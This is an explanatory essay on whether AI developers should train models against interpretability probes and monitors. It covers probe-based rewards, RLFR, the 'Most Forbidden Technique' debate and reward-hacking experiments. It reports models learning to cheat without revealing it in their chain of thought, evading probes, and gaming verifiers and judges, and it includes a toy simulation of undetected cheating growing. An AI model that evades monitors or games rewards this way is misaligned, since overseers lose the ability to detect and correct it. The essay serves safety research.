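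KL and perplexity are more informative together, because the logarithm of the perplexity minus the KL per token gives the steered model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. At step 300 the entropy is ln 6.0 − 0.70, or 1.09, down from 1.79 at the start. The equivalent number of equally likely tokens at each position falls from 6.0 to 5.9, 5.4, 3.0 and finally 1.1 at step 400, when the model has almost no choice left, as happens when a model repeats "thank you". This calculation needs no judge and can run at every step, but it can't replace the judge because a useful fixed opening also lowers entropy.

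A drop in the judge's average score is convincing only if the judge has scored enough replies. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the difference between two checkpoints' average scores has a standard error of about 1.1 with 10 replies each and 0.35 with 100. A 2-point drop could be due to chance with 10 replies per checkpoint, but that is very unlikely with 100.

A controller could also raise the probe's score without changing the curt reply. At a strength of 5, the reward would be 0.982, with KL near zero, perplexity at 6.0 and the judge's score still at 4.0. Because no logged value would fall, the sign to watch for is a judge's score that doesn't rise with the reward.

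If the controller steers only the layer that the probe reads, the engineer can check directly by applying the probe just before the controller adds its vector. This gives the same score as a frozen copy would, which is 0.50 for the curt reply. The check would not catch the breakdown in the table, because this probe counts repeated thanks as polite. The scores after the start would be 0.60, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.75, still rising at step 400.

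### Why one measure must stay out of the reward

If the company added the judge's score to the reward, training would favour replies that the judge overrates, and a rising score would no longer be good evidence of better replies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment without steering or an activation reward. A model trained against an automatic verifier that accepted some wrong answers. Over 20 rounds, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The same changes occurred with all five seeds.

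In that experiment, more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before this training began, so an independent check at the start would have exposed the problem. Each run sampled only 320 answers in total, so a check every few hundred answers could have come too late.

Anyone tracking an outside measure also needs a rule for when to stop the run. Wong and colleagues count a run as failed if cheating replies outnumber correct ones, or if the share of correct answers falls below half the original model's. The second condition catches a model that has stopped cheating only because its answers have broken down. In the invented log, a similar rule that stops the run when the judge's score falls below half its starting value would take effect at step 400. Stopping at a clear drop from the best score so far would end the run at step 300.

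Choosing the best checkpoint by the judge's score is a mild form of optimisation. If five checkpoints are equally good and each average has a standard error of 0.25, the highest will look about 0.3 points better than it is. Rescoring that checkpoint on fresh prompts removes this error, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently overrates certain phrases. A factual check has different weaknesses from a judge. For the refund question, a program could test whether the reply gives the date in the company's order record. If the company later adds that test to the reward, it will need another measure that isn't part of the reward.

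## The dispute over training on a model's internals

Some researchers want developers to keep every tool that reads a model's activations out of training, so that the tools can still check the finished model. Others think some training on activations is worth studying, or even using. Both sides rely mostly on argument. They discuss rewards and penalties that change a model's own weights and hardly mention learned steering policies.

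### Selecting for what the detector misses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the basic objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If training penalises a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought, it partly makes bad thoughts rarer and partly favours bad thoughts that the detector doesn't recognise.

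Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, turned the objection into a prohibition in 2025, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). The passage allows training on a model's final output, but never on how the model produced it or on the readings of a tool that inspects the process. Mowshowitz calls breaking this rule "the Most Forbidden Technique". People need the tool to find out when the model is misbehaving, and training on its readings teaches the model to defeat it.

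*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recounts the best-known evidence, an OpenAI experiment by Baker and colleagues. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks against a monitor that looked for cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning. The monitor read text, not activations, so the result applies to activation rewards only by analogy.

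In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), the pseudonymous writer williawa accepts Yudkowsky's premise but argues that methods differ greatly in how much hiding they cause for a given improvement. If an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 replies as cheating at the start of training, nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training reinforces honesty much more than evasion.

This is a good argument about the first updates, but the balance can change later. Suppose 15 of the 16 unflagged replies are honest and one is a cheat that the probe missed. Honest replies earn an average reward of 0.35 because many fail the task, missed cheats earn 1, and flagged cheats earn 0. If each update multiplies the share of each kind of reply by e^(0.1 × reward) and rescales the total to 100 per cent, the shares change as follows.

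| Updates | Honest | Cheating, flagged | Cheating, missed | All cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 53% |
| 20 | 56% | 30% | 14% | 44% |
| 40 | 46% | 12% | 42% | 54% |
| 80 | 8% | below 1% | 92% | 92% |

After 20 updates, the method works as williawa expects. After 40, the model cheats as often as it did at the start, but the probe flags only a quarter as many replies. If honest replies always succeeded and also received a reward of 1, cheats that the probe missed would never exceed about 6 per cent. The outcome depends on how much reward honest replies receive as well as on the probe's accuracy.

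### How the reward reaches the activations

Williawa ranks four designs from most to least damaging to the probe:

1. Training passes gradients through the probe into the model.
2. Reinforcement learning uses the probe's score on the model's live activations.
3. Reinforcement learning uses the probe's score on a frozen copy.
4. The system has separate parts for beliefs and values, and the reward doesn't directly update the beliefs that the probe reads.

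The difference between the first three comes from the gradient of the average reward. If the reward r_θ depends on the weights θ through the live activations, the full gradient has two terms:

∇J = E[r_θ ∇ log π_θ] + E[∇r_θ]

The gradient of the expected reward has two terms. The first makes high-scoring replies more likely, and the second changes the activations so that the same reply scores higher. Passing gradients through the probe includes the second term. A policy gradient leaves it out, and the term is zero when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, because training doesn't change that copy's activations for a given reply.

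The probe may still fail when the second term is left out, because an update that makes some replies more likely also changes activations as a side effect. Wong and colleagues found substantial drift under reinforcement learning with a probe penalty. Wehner and Fritz passed gradients through their probe and saw only a small loss of accuracy. The two experiments differ too much to justify reversing williawa's order, but they don't support it for the first two designs.

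A policy gradient gives less protection with a controller that samples its steering strength, because the first term then reinforces high strengths directly.

### Interpretability as an untouched test

Critics also worry that training on a model's activations removes a way to check the model. A developer who trains on outputs can still inspect the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still inspect the activations. If a developer trains on the activations and then finds nothing wrong in them, the model may have improved or may have learned to hide the problem, and the developer has no earlier stage to inspect to find out which.

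*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, arguing for research into training on a model's internals. He points out that developers need to train models for situations where good behaviour is hard to specify. Some goals may be easier to define using the model's internals, such as acting for the right reasons and not just because the model knows that someone is watching. All training optimises a stand-in for what people want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this on behaviour but forbid it on internals. He argues that whether training on internals does harm depends on facts that nobody yet knows.

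His critics have a reason to treat training on activations differently from training on outputs: activations come earlier in the process and can reveal what the output conceals. John Wentworth, whom the same post discusses, goes further than Mowshowitz and objects even to training against detectors of bad outputs, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Wentworth's position is not open to the charge of inconsistency, but it would rule out the methods that developers now use to make assistants helpful and harmless.

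A reader's comment under williawa's post puts the choice between testing and training in numbers. Suppose that a developer uses interpretability only as a test, and trains new models until one passes. Each model is misaligned and caught with probability p_c, misaligned and missed with probability p_u, and otherwise aligned. The model that passes is misaligned with probability

p_u / (1 − p_c)

Training on the detector is better than using it as a test only if training leaves a lower probability of hidden misalignment. With a 0.3 probability of detectable failure (p_c) and a 0.1 probability of undetectable failure (p_u), the test leaves a risk of about 14 per cent. If training turned every detectable failure into a good model, the risk would be 10 per cent. If it turned a share f of them into hidden failures, the risk would be 0.1 + 0.3f, which exceeds 14 per cent once f is above about one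 in seven.

Williawa replied that this is the wrong way to analyse the problem, because a single model can behave well in some situations and badly in others. The calculation also ignores the cost of discarding models. A developer needs about 1.4 training runs on average with p_c = 0.3, but ten with p_c = 0.9. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* (2025) says that a developer's choice of which measures to keep in reserve affects the cost of retraining, among other things. It concludes that some measures are more useful in training and others as tests.

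### Goodfire's case for guiding training

Goodfire, the company behind RLFR, makes the most ambitious case for using interpretability in training. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes current practice in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) as guesswork in which developers train a model, evaluate it, change the data or the objective, and try again. He wants developers to see what each example would teach the model and to choose what it learns.

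McGrath gives the example of a text that solves simple maths problems in pirate speech. Training on many such texts makes a model better at maths but also teaches it to always talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire takes the gradient in the residual stream, computes its inner product with each SAE feature's direction, weights the result by the feature's activation, and averages over the text. The features' labels then show which changes concern maths and which concern pirates. Under McGrath's plan, another language model could use written principles to decide what the trained model should learn from each example.

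Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns to express the same habit another way. McGrath concludes that a method should not fight gradient descent, and reports that Goodfire has found algorithms that training has not bypassed so far, though the essay doesn't give their details. He accepts that training directly through a probe makes the model fool the probe, and presents the frozen copy in RLFR as one way to avoid this.

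Lower cost is another reason for developers to be interested in training on a model's internals. Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR's 360 training steps cost about $2,500. The same budget would have paid for only three to five steps if Gemini with web search had supplied the reward.

Critics doubt that selecting parts of a gradient escapes Mowshowitz's objection. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) grants that the method differs structurally from penalising bad thoughts but questions whether the difference matters. It would matter if the labels covered everything the model was learning, but otherwise training can shift the unwanted learning into parts of the gradient whose labels are missing or misleading.

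McGrath calls the loss of interpretability as a test "a real tension". He suggests guiding training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and keeping those that need more for examining the finished model. The second group could include activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that run long investigations. He concedes that tools based on the same assumptions may miss the same problems, and that all such solutions are hypothetical and need extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run.

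### Conditions for an exception

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks the straightforward method is almost certainly a very bad idea unless interpretability tools become robust to evasion, which he considers unlikely. He makes an exception for a design based on the human brain.

People can feel compassion just because they believe a distant friend is suffering. From this, Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to activity inside the brain's learned model of the world. In his account this doesn't ruin the reward signal, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants, but it doesn't directly change the beliefs it is read from.

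Byrnes soon added a correction. If the system already has a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector, training will make the system repeat it, even though the reward didn't create the plan. The reward could also improve a plan that only partly evades the detector. He still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the usual method.

Language models have no such division. A commenter on his post suggested *gradient routing*, which would confine the reward's updates to the weights responsible for desires, but added that such weights may not exist. The politeness controller is partly divided in this way because its reward never changes the language model's weights, but this doesn't protect a probe at the steered layer.

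On another conditional view, the danger depends on what the probe captures. A linear probe is easy to evade if the model can store the same information in a different direction without performing worse. A probe would be more robust if it read something that the model couldn't encode differently without damaging its own reasoning. Supporters of this view want a developer to explain, before training starts, why evasion would be harder than good behaviour.

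That comparison also depends on the task. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded a model for harmful replies that the probe failed to detect, so it could score well only by evading the probe. RLFR's model could earn its reward by correcting a false claim or withdrawing it. Advocates of limited use therefore argue that a probe doesn't need to withstand every attack if the model can earn the reward more easily by being honest.

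*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* recommends training on the internal measure once, at the end. The post imagines a robot that scans people's brains and removes those who show the most anger. If the robot does this over many generations, people evolve to be just as angry but harder to read. If it does this once and evolution then stops, the people who remain really are less angry.

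Williawa prefers to train on internals near the beginning of training, because good motives may persist once a model has them and a smarter model would be harder to train. The two posts' recommendations conflict, and neither post includes a test of its own. Even a single round of selection can over-optimize a proxy reward, as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n results showed.

Developers could also monitor the internal measure without training on it. A commenter on williawa's post proposes stopping the run when a reward-hacking detector's reading starts to rise, fixing the training tasks that allowed cheating, and restarting from a point before the rise. The detector's reading is never part of the reward. Williawa replies that this could also undermine the detector, because a run in which the model cheats undetected would continue.

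### What is in use

Goodfire sells a platform called Silico, which costs businesses $1,000 per user per month. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments, and offers access on request. Silico began as an internal tool, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam.

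When Goodfire announced a private beta in July 2026, it also described how Silico had reproduced RLFR. The company thus offers training on activation rewards as a feature of its platform. Goodfire developed both the method and the platform, so the reproduction isn't an independent replication. It also doesn't show how many customers, if any, train models this way.

No known public report describes a frontier developer training a released model on a reward read from its activations. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because developers publish few details of their later training stages. Goodfire itself doesn't recommend such training yet. *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a March 2026 interview with Balsam and McGrath, describes their techniques as immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models today.

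The boundary between "forbidden" and ordinary training is also not sharp. Many developers have trained models with ordinary reward models, which score the activations of a separate model. Critics are concerned about training with tools that people need for inspecting the model being trained.

### Where the facts are missing

The sides expect different results from longer training. RLFR's probes still worked after training that barely changed the model, and Prasad and colleagues call this "only a first data point". A much longer run with the same reward, checked against labels that didn't come from the probes, would show whether honest corrections keep increasing faster than errors that the probes miss.

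McGrath's plan to split the tools works only if monitors kept out of training stay accurate when the one used in training fails. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, judges kept out of training lost accuracy along with the one used in it, but Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes stayed accurate. No one has trained a model on a probe and then checked whether activation oracles or investigating agents can still find what the probe misses.

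Nanda's argument is stronger if activations provide information that a text-based reward can't. In RLFR, probes beat the model's own written grades, but in Wu and Tang's coding task, a text judge came close to the best activation penalty. Where a text-based reward works as well as one based on activations, a developer gains little by training on activations and giving up an internal check.

They also differ over what happens with more capable models. Williawa concedes that the argument about early training probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe, but expects weaker systems to find this difficult. Yudkowsky's warning is mainly about systems more capable than people. RLFR used a model with 12 billion parameters, and the coding experiments used models with about 3 to 4 billion, so their results can't show when models become able to plan around a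 probe.
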